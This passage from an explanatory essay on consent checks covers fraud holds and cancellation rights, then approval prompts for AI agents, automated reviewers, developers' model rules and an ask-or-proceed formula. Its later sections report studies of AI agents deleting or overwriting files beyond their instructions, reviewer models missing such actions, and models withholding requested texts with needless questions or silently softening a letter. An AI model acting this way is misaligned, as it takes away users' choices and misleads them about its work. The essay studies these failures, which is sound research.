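Banks and brokers can instead delay only suspicious transactions. Since October 2024, British payment firms have been able to hold a payment when they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has tricked the customer into making it. Previously, a payment normally had to arrive by the end of the next business day. A firm may now take up to four business days to contact the customer or the police. It must generally tell the customer that it is holding the payment and why, and compensate her for any interest or charges the delay causes.

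The power covers only sterling payments within the United Kingdom, but it gives banks a lawful way to ask more than Barclays asked Mrs Philipp. An employee can use the delay to find out who told the customer to pay and to check the story with the supposed investigator or builder. If the employee only asks again whether the customer wants to pay, a well-coached victim will say yes again.

American brokers have a similar power under Rule 2165 of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. They may hold a withdrawal or trade if they reasonably believe that someone is exploiting a client who is 65 or over, or a younger adult whose impairment prevents her from protecting her own interests. The hold can last 15 business days. The broker can extend it if an internal review supports the suspicion, up to a total of 55 business days if it has also reported the matter to the authorities. The broker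 must normally notify the client and any trusted contact she has named. Age alone isn't a sufficient reason for a hold, but a healthy client of 66 may still resent being treated differently from one of 64.

Targeted holds spare most people the wait, but they depend on how well firms spot trouble. A bank can count the suspicious payments that customers cancel during a hold, but some of those may be genuine purchases that a nervous customer abandoned. To tell how often holds stop fraud and how often they put customers off genuine purchases, the bank would have to find out which payments were fraudulent, including some of those it let through.

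### Cancelling afterwards

Unlike a waiting period, a right to withdraw lets people act at once and change their minds later. Consumers in the European Union generally have 14 days to cancel an online purchase without giving a reason. Since 19 June 2026, sellers have had to provide a clearly labelled online function for doing so wherever the right applies. The consumer identifies the contract and then presses a second button to confirm the withdrawal, which is itself a small consent check.

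Someone who is sure of what she wants loses almost nothing under this rule. The seller bears much of the cost through returns and refunds, though it may pass some of this on in higher prices. But the buyer has to notice her mistake in time. She may also keep something she would never have bought after a week's thought, because returning it is a nuisance or she has grown used to owning it.

The right of withdrawal also has exceptions, including financial products whose price moves with the market. Without this exception, the woman with the savings could buy her shares, wait 13 days and cancel only if they had fallen. No right of withdrawal can recover money that a fraudster has moved out of reach, or bring back someone who has died.

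### Who bears the cost of waiting

A delay affects people differently depending on how settled their wishes are and whether they will get another chance.

| Rule | People with settled wishes | People who might change their minds | People who cannot return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon's 15 days | Another two weeks of illness | Time to drop the request | Patients who die or lose capacity first, unless exempt |
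| Medicaid's 30 days | A form signed well before the birth | Time away from a doctor's pressure | Women who miss the operation while in hospital |
| Utah's 72 hours | About eight days, with travel and lost work | Time to consider an unwanted or uncertain choice | Women who pass a clinic's limit or can't afford a second trip |
| Handgun waits | A few days without the gun | A chance to survive a crisis | Threatened buyers who come to harm before they collect it |
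| Fraud holds | A late payment | A chance to discover the deception | Buyers who lose a deal while they wait |
| EU withdrawal | Very little | Two weeks to cancel | People whose purchase is exempt |

The people who approve of a waiting period are not always the ones it burdens. In *Postpartum Patient Perspectives on the US Medicaid Waiting Period for Permanent Contraception*, patients who approved of the 30-day wait had often changed their minds about sterilization, while those who disapproved had still wanted the operation and often never got it. Averaging the patients' opinions would hide this difference, as would counting how many women were sterilized.

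Some people who still want something can't come back for it after a long wait, especially the sickest and poorest patients. This weakens the defense that anyone who really wants it will return. An Oregon patient may die on the tenth day, and a woman in Utah may be unable to get time off work for a second appointment. Neither has changed her mind, but the records don't distinguish them from people who have.

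## Approval prompts in software and AI agents

An approval prompt is a request from software for the user to allow or refuse an action before it runs. Answering one takes a second or two, which is far less of a burden than a week's wait. But an AI agent, a program that edits files, runs commands and uses other services to finish a task, may show its user dozens of prompts in an afternoon, and the user may eventually press "Allow" without reading them.

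Every click on "Allow" is consent in one of Beauchamp and Faden's two senses, because it satisfies the software's rules as a signature satisfies a hospital's. It is consent in the other sense, an autonomous authorization, only if the user understood what they were allowing and meant to allow it. Researchers can't tell that from a single click, but they can compare how often people click "Allow" for things they want and for things they don't. The closer the two rates are, the weaker a click is as evidence of autonomous authorization.

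### Browser warnings and habituation

Web browsers asked people to make such decisions long before AI agents did. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used records of more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. People continued past a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which concern the security of a connection. They continued past 70.2 per cent of Chrome's SSL warnings, according to Bitdefender's *Users more aware of browser security warnings study finds*. Akhawe and Felt concluded that warnings can work. Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to promote the safe choice, and the share of people who heeded it rose from 37 to 62 per cent.

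Even a well-designed warning can become less effective through habituation, in which people pay less attention to something after seeing it repeatedly. Researchers have observed habituation in both brain imaging and behaviour. CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports that Akhawe and Felt advised designers to limit the number of warnings people encounter.

People also click through warnings for reasons other than inattention. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that Chrome users ignored a fifth of malware warnings on average, and that browsing history affected how often they did so. Someone who visits a site every day may read the warning and not believe it, like Feinberg's pedestrian at the bridge.

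### Approval rates in Claude Code

The AI company Anthropic has published figures on how often users accept approval prompts in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported a rate of 93 per cent, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97 per cent.

Neither figure proves that users weren't paying attention. Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times, and 97 of the requests are for things the user wants. A user who reads every request carefully will approve 97 per cent of them, the same rate as someone who reads nothing and refuses three at random. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve by reflex.

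The rise from 93 to 97 per cent is just as ambiguous, because users may have grown careless or the agent may have improved and made fewer unwanted requests. The figures also leave out people who had stopped answering prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. This suggests that people read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A programmer may reject a plan because she prefers a different method, even if she sees no danger in it.

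### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Researchers can test whether people read approval prompts by planting a request that any attentive person should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one prompt's text changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not have run anything dangerous.

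Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, a setting in which an AI model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. The model blocked 937 of them (89 per cent), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the model let through.

The testers' catch rate for dangerous commands also fell over a session, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. Habituation would explain this, but so might differences between the testers. People who click without reading get through prompts faster, so they may have been overrepresented among those who had answered 50.

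Testers were working in an environment built for the study and had no files of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful. The model's 89 per cent means little without its rate of false alarms, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command. In March, Anthropic had reported that an earlier version blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, so the model wasn't catching dangerous commands by blocking everything.

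On these figures, a refusal is much better evidence of what a user wants than an approval is. If users approve 97 per cent of requests in general and 86 per cent of dangerous ones, they are only about 1.1 times as likely to allow an ordinary request as a dangerous one, but between four and five times as likely to refuse a dangerous request as an ordinary one. These ratios are approximate, because the figures come from different groups of people.

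Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions in which users approved actions manually and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and may have used them for different kinds of work. An AI model also graded the harm.

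Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer prompts, because it sells the agent and says that auto mode makes its models more practical to leave running for hours. It made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans in August, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Minor flaws in the experiment could hardly explain a catch rate as low as 13.6 per cent, but outside researchers should repeat the test. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That may be good advice even if people are poor at reviewing routine prompts, since checking one important change is different from answering a fifty-first request.

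### How programmers describe their own decisions

Programmers report paying closer attention. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee thought constant approval defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

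About 77 per cent of survey respondents said they looked more closely at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent said they did so when a request was unexpected. If they do this, they could approve nearly everything and still stop the few requests that matter. The paid testers, however, approved 86 per cent of commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. Programmers may overestimate how closely they read, or a dangerous command may not stand out among routine ones. The survey respondents were also volunteers, recruited largely through professional contacts and online communities, so they may have cared more about permissions than most programmers do.

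Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A programmer who allows the same kind of command 20 times before a deadline may have been too busy to object. If the software stops asking because of those approvals, she loses a choice she never meant to give up.

### Rules that users write in advance

Users could avoid many prompts by deciding beforehand what an agent may do. The case for doing so assumes that people will settle at least some permissions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this assumption with 113 American adults who did not work in the software industry.

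Each participant supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day, in which it sorted email, arranged a trip to the airport and dealt with plans afterwards. It attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, and seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond it. Prompts described every action in plain language and gave the recipient, data or amount involved. Participants used one of three designs:

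- **Action-by-action approval.** Thirty-four people allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- **Review by a model.** An AI model let eight actions run and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. Forty-four people used this design.
- **User-written rules.** Thirty-five people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories ran automatically.

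User-written rules gave the weakest protection, blocking 39.6 per cent of the overreach, compared with 59.6 per cent when people approved each action and 53.9 per cent when they had the reviewing model. After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than action-by-action approval (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The adjusted gap between rules and model review was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

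Most participants used their rules to postpone the decision. Participants wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and ten were "allow". The "ask" rules sent 199 of the 245 overreach actions back to the user, who approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so users had personally approved most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

The table shows how often people approved each action when a prompt asked them about it.

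| Overreach action | Action-by-action approval | Review by a model | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
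| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column includes only people whose rule for that category said "ask". Those who had chosen "never" saw no prompt, so the remaining participants may have been more permissive to begin with. That doesn't account for the whole difference. Among everyone with user-written rules, including those who had chosen "allow" or "never", 19 of 35 let the assistant read their private messages, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that approved each action. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't show this. People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

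The rules also saved little time. They reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but when Yan included the time people spent writing the rules, the total was 129 seconds, compared with 142 for action-by-action approval. That difference could have been due to chance. The saving might grow over time, since people would write the rules once and use them every day.

Broad categories explain some of the reluctance to commit. A person who wanted the assistant to book her $35 ride to the airport but not buy a lounge pass couldn't express that with one rule about spending. None of the tasks required the assistant to read private information, however, so "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach there without interfering with any task. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", perhaps because they couldn't know in advance that no legitimate request would come up.

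Users may want an overreach action that they approve. All 31 people whose rules required a prompt for the airport call allowed it, and some may have been glad the assistant thought of it. Yan labelled actions by whether the task required them, not by whether the user wanted them. If a user reads the assistant's proposal to spend $12 on insurance and agrees, she has extended her instructions, and a soft paternalist has no reason to call the result a failure.

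Participants' earlier answers give more reason for doubt. Before the simulated day, they said how they would want an assistant to handle similar cases. In 56 instances, a prompt offered an action for which the participant had answered "never", and the participant approved it in 24 of them. They may have changed their minds after seeing the details or been trying to get through the list.

Overall, the clicks in Yan's experiment were better evidence than those in Anthropic's. People who reviewed each action approved 94 per cent of the necessary actions and 40 per cent of those that overreached, so they were about 2.3 times as likely to approve an action when the task required it. They answered only 18 prompts, all in plain language, whereas the professional testers saw commands and sometimes answered more than 50. This suggests that fewer and clearer prompts produce more meaningful answers,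 although the studies differed in many other ways.

The study took participants about 11 minutes on average, and the simulation put nobody's money or messages at risk. Yan also recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, to bring it closer in size to the others. In the original randomized sample, the gap between rules and action-by-action approval was larger, at 25 points, but only 16 people in that sample used rules.

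### What the prompt leaves out

Many prompts give users less information than Yan's did. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, a prompt had failed to show what the action would do, with a few reports falling into both categories.

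A prompt that displays a command gives the user what Feinberg would call a thin description. She may allow the agent to run a setup script without knowing that it will overwrite her work. Programmers can sometimes work out the effects by reading the command, but even they may not understand a long one.

The harm is often permanent. Among cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users had recovered their files, they classed 40 per cent as unrecoverable, including partial losses. Another 29 per cent took substantial effort to put right. These percentages don't measure how often agents damage files in ordinary use, because most of the reports came from a website where programmers discuss software faults, and people rarely report an agent that worked properly. An AI agent did much of the labelling, which the researchers then reviewed.

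Users can also misunderstand why an agent requests data. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants first picked the data they thought each task required, then decided what the assistant could share. The researchers included some requests for data the assistant didn't need.

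Participants agreed to share data that a task did not need about 78 per cent of the time when they wrongly thought it was necessary, and about 38 per cent of the time when they recognised it was not. Misunderstanding what a task required may explain much of the oversharing, though people who spotted the unnecessary requests may simply have been more cautious. Participants were more careful with obviously sensitive information, such as social security numbers, and sometimes withheld it even when the task required it.

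The study tested hypothetical choices, and the researchers decided which data each task required. Someone might not mind sharing a detail that the task doesn't require. The assistant should still tell her that the detail is optional, because she isn't freely choosing to share it if she thinks she has to.

### Undo, plans and clearer requests

If an action is easy to reverse, the software can run it and let the user undo it afterwards. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts or discards them. The agent can also inspect the effects of each command and reverse its own mistakes. Agents corrected the damage in eight of 11 tests with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes stayed in the temporary area, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often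 as those using an ordinary file system and interrupted the user less.

This follows Feinberg's rule that a reversible choice need not be as voluntary as an irreversible one. But the researchers tested their own system, and it covers only files. A file system can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS asks the user before allowing access to sensitive files. It also moves much of the user's work to the end, when she may accept a list of 200 changes as quickly as she would have clicked through 200 prompts, unless the software shows her which changes matter.

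A shorter review during the task can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. Salerno and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end. Approving a plan has a similar advantage, because the user sees the agent's purpose as well as each step. But the approval covers only what the plan mentions. If the user approves "tidy the project" and the agent decides partway through to delete an old folder, the agent needs either a new approval or a good reason to think that tidying included deletion.

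Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval prompts state whether an action is reversible and how the user could recover from a mistake. They also want software to distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach. A user who won't let an agent open a file of passwords may want it to look elsewhere for the information, or to abandon any plan that involves her passwords.

Most prompts also offer a poor choice between "Allow once" and "Always allow". Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, designed prompts with narrower permissions, such as letting the agent search one folder or send a file to one recipient. They compared these with ordinary prompts in a study of 16 people. Only three said they normally read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always allow" to get rid of the prompts.

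Participants granted lasting permission in 46.3 per cent of their decisions with the new prompts, compared with 13.3 per cent with the ordinary ones. Each grant covered less, so the agent had to ask again before going beyond what was granted. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred the narrower options. Li and colleagues were testing their own design on a very small group, but their result suggests why so many of Yan's participants chose "ask". People may be more willing to commit to a rule when it doesn't have to cover every purchase or message they can imagine.

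### When a model answers for the user

Auto mode goes further than these designs by taking most decisions away from the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the software "makes permission decisions on your behalf". A reviewing model checks an agent's request to delete a file, for example, and can approve it without the user knowing that a decision was needed.

The reviewer can check the agent's actions against the user's wishes only if it has her requests. The version Anthropic described in March received her messages and the agent's actions, and was instructed to treat anything the agent had chosen on its own as unauthorized until she said otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on a program) did not authorize deleting a whole batch of them. The developers also tried a version that received the actions without the user's messages. It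 missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

Anthropic tested the chosen version on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and it missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses that the developers examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. In one case, the user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed change to a program, and the model treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. An adviser makes the same kind of mistake by treating a client's request to sort out her finances as consent to sell her house.

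A reviewer that stops an action the user never requested restrains the agent rather than the user, so it is no more paternalistic than a bank that rejects a forged cheque. If she clearly asked for the action and the reviewer stops it for her own good, it interferes with her choice, though less so if she can go ahead anyway. Anthropic says that the model should never approve some actions, such as sending company secrets outside the company, but that a user can leave auto mode or run the command herself. Her employer may also have forbidden the action, and a rule that protects the employer isn't paternalistic towards her.

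Letting an action through can also fail to respect the user. If the reviewer approves a purchase that she would have refused, it has spent her money without her consent rather than protected her from herself. She might have accepted that risk by choosing auto mode, knowing that it makes mistakes, but that argument is weaker when auto mode is the default. Anthropic said that it would notify users and keep any default they had already set, but someone who dismisses the notice without reading it has consented no more than someone who approves prompts without reading them.

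A model could instead learn from the user's own decisions. Wu and colleagues built one that predicted people's choices about sharing data with 85.1 per cent accuracy, or 66.9 per cent when it had no record of the person's earlier decisions. Such a model may suit the user better than a general standard of safety. But it learns to predict what the user would click, and people in the study often shared data because they misunderstood what the task required. A model that accurately predicted those choices would repeat the mistake without giving the user a chance to notice it.

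Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions in which they had identified 291 actions that went beyond what the user had approved. Claude Code's auto mode stopped six of these actions, while their own system caught 278. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another. The comparison favours their system, which they had built to detect such actions, and they acknowledge that auto mode has a different purpose. It still shows that a reviewer can apply a reasonable standard of danger and miss the limits that a user thought she had set.

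Participants in the study were wary of letting auto mode decide for them, and 14 of the 16 said they would use it only for low-stakes tasks. When the researchers described a case in which auto mode would approve an action and the narrower permissions would make the agent ask, all 16 preferred to be asked. Saying so about one hypothetical request takes little effort, though, and most of the participants dismissed real prompts with "Always allow".

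A model can also select which actions need approval and leave the decision to the user, as the reviewer in Yan's experiment did. It compared each action with the assigned task and referred all seven cases of overreach to the user, while reducing prompts from 18 to ten. Participants approved 46 per cent of the overreach. Some may have clicked without thinking, but they could all choose whether to have the insurance.

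## When an AI assistant should ask, warn or proceed

A model that lets some of an agent's actions run and refers the rest to the user needs a way to tell which actions justify an interruption. An assistant in an ordinary chat faces a similar decision when a user asks for help with something risky. It can help, warn the user and then help, or ask before going on. Two of the largest AI developers have published what they want their models to do in such cases, and researchers have begun to test how the models behave.

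### The developers' written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models, including those behind ChatGPT, to behave. The current version, introduced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups its rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic published its equivalent, a constitution for Claude, in January 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the AI commentator thezvi, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, but the two companies give fairly similar advice on consent checks.

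OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to let people make their own decisions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI understands human agency as people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". Anthropic tells Claude to respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives. If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude may say so but should then fix it her way. A soft paternalist would likewise tell a human adviser to voice any concerns and then follow the person's decision.

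The companies keep more discretion over legal activities that endanger only the user. Anthropic tells Claude to weigh the user's welfare against her autonomy, and generally to err on the side of autonomy. This permits slightly more interference than soft paternalism does, because Feinberg would not weigh an informed adult's free choice against her welfare.

In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) aimed to maximize users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. To avoid paternalism, it made as many rules as possible into defaults that users could change, sometimes just by how they phrased a request. It also named categories of request that a model should not simply obey, and cited requests for self-harm instructions as an example of a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm.

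Refusing all such requests goes further than soft paternalism, since the refusal doesn't depend on whether the user's choice is voluntary. A soft paternalist could reply that a chat can't provide enough evidence that the choice is voluntary when a mistake could be fatal. That reply is reasonable for nearly everyone who asks, but it leaves a competent person with no way to show that their choice is voluntary. OpenAI also has non-paternalistic motives, such as protecting itself from legal and reputational harm.

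Anthropic tells Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Under OpenAI's current rules, as thezvi describes them, a model should also check when it expects that the user might not endorse the request on reflection. This would cover a user who is about to delete the only copy of his work, and checking with him is plainly soft paternalism. But the model can only predict what someone would think on reflection. If it bases the prediction on what sensible people usually want, it will check with users who have unusual values more often than with anyone else.

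Sometimes a model can proceed without asking. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an OpenAI example in which a user who has previously mentioned that she likes predictable hours wants help comparing job offers. The model may rely on that preference as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets her correct it. This is an easy case because a wrong guess does her no harm if she can see it. thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases.

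Both companies want more care with actions that are hard to undo. OpenAI gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples, and warns of an assistant that responds to "clean up my desktop" by deleting everything on it. Because stopping a long task to wait for a person wastes time, Anthropic wants Claude to keep working where it can, for instance by making choices that are easy to reverse. But it wants Claude to be especially careful just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile.

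OpenAI used to prevent users from overriding its rule about controlling side effects, but the rule is now only a user-level default, which users can override. This change, which thezvi regrets, should trouble a soft paternalist less, because a user who tells the model to stop checking consents to the risk in advance. However, the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules also let developers override user-level defaults. If that still holds, a company that builds an app on OpenAI's model could switch off the checks for customers who never knew about them.

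Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated guidelines. But training on such a document can change what a model does. In *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote its own practice dilemmas from a text adapted partly from Claude's constitution. The dilemmas came in pairs that differed in one important fact, such as whether the agent had authorization. After training on them, the model took unethical actions in 3.8 per cent of runs of one test, down from 79.1 per cent. The study measured safety, so this doesn't show that the model also learned when to ask.

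### A formula for when to ask

Anthropic's idea that a pause can be worth its cost suggests a simple formula. Suppose an assistant is about to act on a request, and let:

- *p* be the chance that the action is not what the person wants;
- *r* be the chance that, if it isn't, a question will reveal this;
- *L* be what she would lose, measured by her own values;
- *c* be the cost of asking.

If the assistant goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the person bears the cost *c*, and she still suffers the loss whenever the action is wrong and the question fails to reveal it. The expected total is then *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Asking is better when this is smaller than *pL*, which simplifies to a rule: ask when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*. (In the earlier formula about stopping a choice, *p* stood for confidence that the choice was voluntary enough. Here it is the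 chance of a mistake.)

The numbers in the next two cases are invented. A user asks her assistant to move a meeting from three o'clock to four. There is a 2 per cent chance that the assistant has picked the wrong meeting, a question would reveal the error half the time, and correcting it later would take her five minutes. Asking would therefore save her 0.02 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.05 minutes on average, or three seconds. Answering would take her 15 seconds, so the assistant should move the meeting and tell her which one it moved.

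She then asks it to close an old email account, which will permanently erase twelve years of messages. There is a 5 per cent chance that she doesn't realise this and would object. If so, a question that mentions the messages has a 60 per cent chance of revealing the problem. Suppose she would spend 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes, to get the messages back. Asking is then worth 0.05 × 0.6 × 2,400 = 72 minutes of her time and takes about one minute, so the assistant should ask.

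If she replies that she knows the messages will be lost, the chance of a mistake might fall to 0.2 per cent. A second question might have only a 5 per cent chance of revealing the mistake, since someone who has just said yes will probably say yes again. The product is now 0.24 minutes, or about 14 seconds, which is less than the time it takes to ask. Under the rule, the assistant should therefore close the account, and this result doesn't require a separate principle against nagging.

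A warning that doesn't delay the action interrupts the user less than a question, but it helps only if she can still do something about the problem. If the assistant tells her that her new meeting time clashes with a dental appointment, she can move the meeting again. If closing an account deletes her messages, telling her after the account is closed would be useless.

The rule counts only the user's own losses, so it doesn't account for harm to other people. It would also let an assistant spend a dollar of the user's money without permission if she lost less on average from unwanted purchases than from answering questions. Many people would mind not being asked more than they would mind losing the dollar. *L* can include how much she minds, but the assistant is unlikely to know this, and a flat rule against spending money without permission may serve her better than an estimate.

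### The hidden cost of needless questions

The calculation treats each question separately, but people who have answered many prompts may stop reading them. A needless question can therefore lower *r* for every later question.

In the invented example, say the assistant asks about 250 meetings a year, and *r* has fallen from 60 per cent to 20 by the time it asks about the email account. The question about the account is then worth 24 minutes instead of 72. Spread over the 250 meeting questions, that 48-minute loss is nearly 12 seconds each. Added to the 15 seconds each question takes directly, the total is about 27 seconds of the user's time.

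Developers can easily overlook this, because the team that adds a prompt about meetings may never see what happens to the prompt about deletion. The effect also depends on wording. If every question has the same shape and button, the one about deleting twelve years of messages looks like all the others.

### Whose loss the assistant counts

The rule is softly paternalistic only if *L* is the user's own loss. Suppose a user asks for help planning a solo climb, and has understood and accepted the danger for years. She wants to make the climb, so *p* is close to zero, and asking whether she means it has almost no value.

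Now suppose the developer counts the danger itself as the loss, whatever she thinks of it. By that measure, she is worse off every time she climbs, even by choice, so *p* no longer matters. A question is worth asking whenever the chance of dissuading her, multiplied by the developer's estimate of the harm, exceeds *c*. Under this rule, the assistant should keep questioning her until she gives up or its questions stop having any effect.

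This is hard paternalism, and it breaks Feinberg's ban on judging whether someone's goal is worth the risk. A milder version keeps *p* but replaces the user's valuation of the loss with the assistant's. If the user doesn't care about her old messages and the assistant values them at 40 hours, it interrupts her to protect something she doesn't want. When the assistant knows nothing about her, it has to start by guessing what people value, but her answer should be able to replace that guess.

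### Tests of when models ask

In 2025, Sturgeon, Samuelson, Haimes and Anthis published *HumanAgencyBench*, which tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions. It covers six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to users and not manipulating their values. Language models generated and checked the simulated requests and scored the replies. The assistants' support for users' agency was low to moderate. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a single score for "agency" can hide the fault a soft paternalist would care about most.

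Those models are now old. The test of clarifying questions also uses requests that leave out something important, so an assistant that always asked questions could do well on it. To learn whether a model asks at the right times, researchers need to include requests that require no question.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues did this for programming in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025). They removed details from real programming tasks and had a language model play a user who knew the missing information. Agents solved more of the incomplete tasks when they could question this user, but they struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones. In the formula's terms, their questions had a reasonable *r*, but the agents estimated *p* poorly. A simulated user never gets tired of answering, so the experiment leaves out much of *c*.

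An assistant can also use questions to resist a clear instruction. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six models talk for ten rounds with a simulated executive about his decision to remove an employee, Alex. The executive then asked for a text that went against the direction of the conversation, such as an email offering Alex his job back. Each model went through this 45 times.

| Model | Supplied the requested text | Withheld it |
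|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 41 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 19 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 | 0 |

Five of the models also received the request with no earlier conversation, and they wrote the text all 130 times. Their resistance therefore came from the conversation rather than from a general objection to the request. Language models from two developers classified how the models held back, and agreed on 72 of the 73 cases.

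Claude rarely refused outright. In 38 of its 41 failures, it held the text back while asking the executive to explain or reconsider. He had already said what he wanted, so Claude didn't need to ask. A draft also has no effect until somebody sends it, so *L* is close to zero at that stage under the rule. Claude could have written the email and added its concerns underneath, as Anthropic's constitution recommends for the programmer with the bug. The models were capable of doing this, because when the executive later invited their opinion, 268 of the 270 replies gave one based on the earlier conversation. However, the models might have resisted less if the executive had explained his change of mind.

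Of the 197 texts the models supplied, 71 contained changes the executive had not requested, mostly apologies or softer wording. In another scenario, a founder decided during the conversation not to take the company public and asked for an email telling the board. In 90 replies, the models wrote the email as asked nine times, withheld it 45 times, and 36 times wrote one that only paused or delayed the sale.

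### What asking does to people's decisions

Yang then tested how such responses affect people in an experiment with 360 American adults and a scripted assistant. Participants managed an imaginary investment and worked with the assistant on a letter recommending it to others. After another investor pulled out, participants chose to withdraw too and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling their investment.

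When the assistant wrote the letter at once, 88.3 per cent of participants sent it. Another group first had to answer a polite question about whether to hear the assistant's view or go straight ahead. In that group, 60.7 per cent sent the letter, which was nearly 28 percentage points lower and about the same as when the assistant openly resisted.

Some of those people probably changed their minds for good reasons. Of the 61 participants who got the question, 37 chose to hear the assistant's view, and two-thirds of those then preferred to suspend the investment instead of cancelling it. But 43.3 per cent of the people who got their letter immediately also said afterwards that they preferred suspension, so many participants had never been firmly committed to cancelling. The question also added a step before the letter, and the experiment can't distinguish people who reconsidered from people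 deterred by that step. Nobody had real money at stake. Designers should still allow for the possibility that a question deters people who wanted the action, and should count that loss as part of *c*. Yang concludes that systems should keep such pauses for decisions whose stakes warrant them.

The assistant did more damage when it changed the letter without asking. A user can at least object to an openly paternalistic question. In one group, the assistant produced a letter that suspended the investment and didn't point out the difference. Of the 60 people in that group, 45 sent the letter, and 11 of those 45 said afterwards that they had wanted to cancel. Participants could read the letter first, but they rated the assistant as no more likely to question their decision than did people who got the letter they had asked for.

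### Conversations that users approve of

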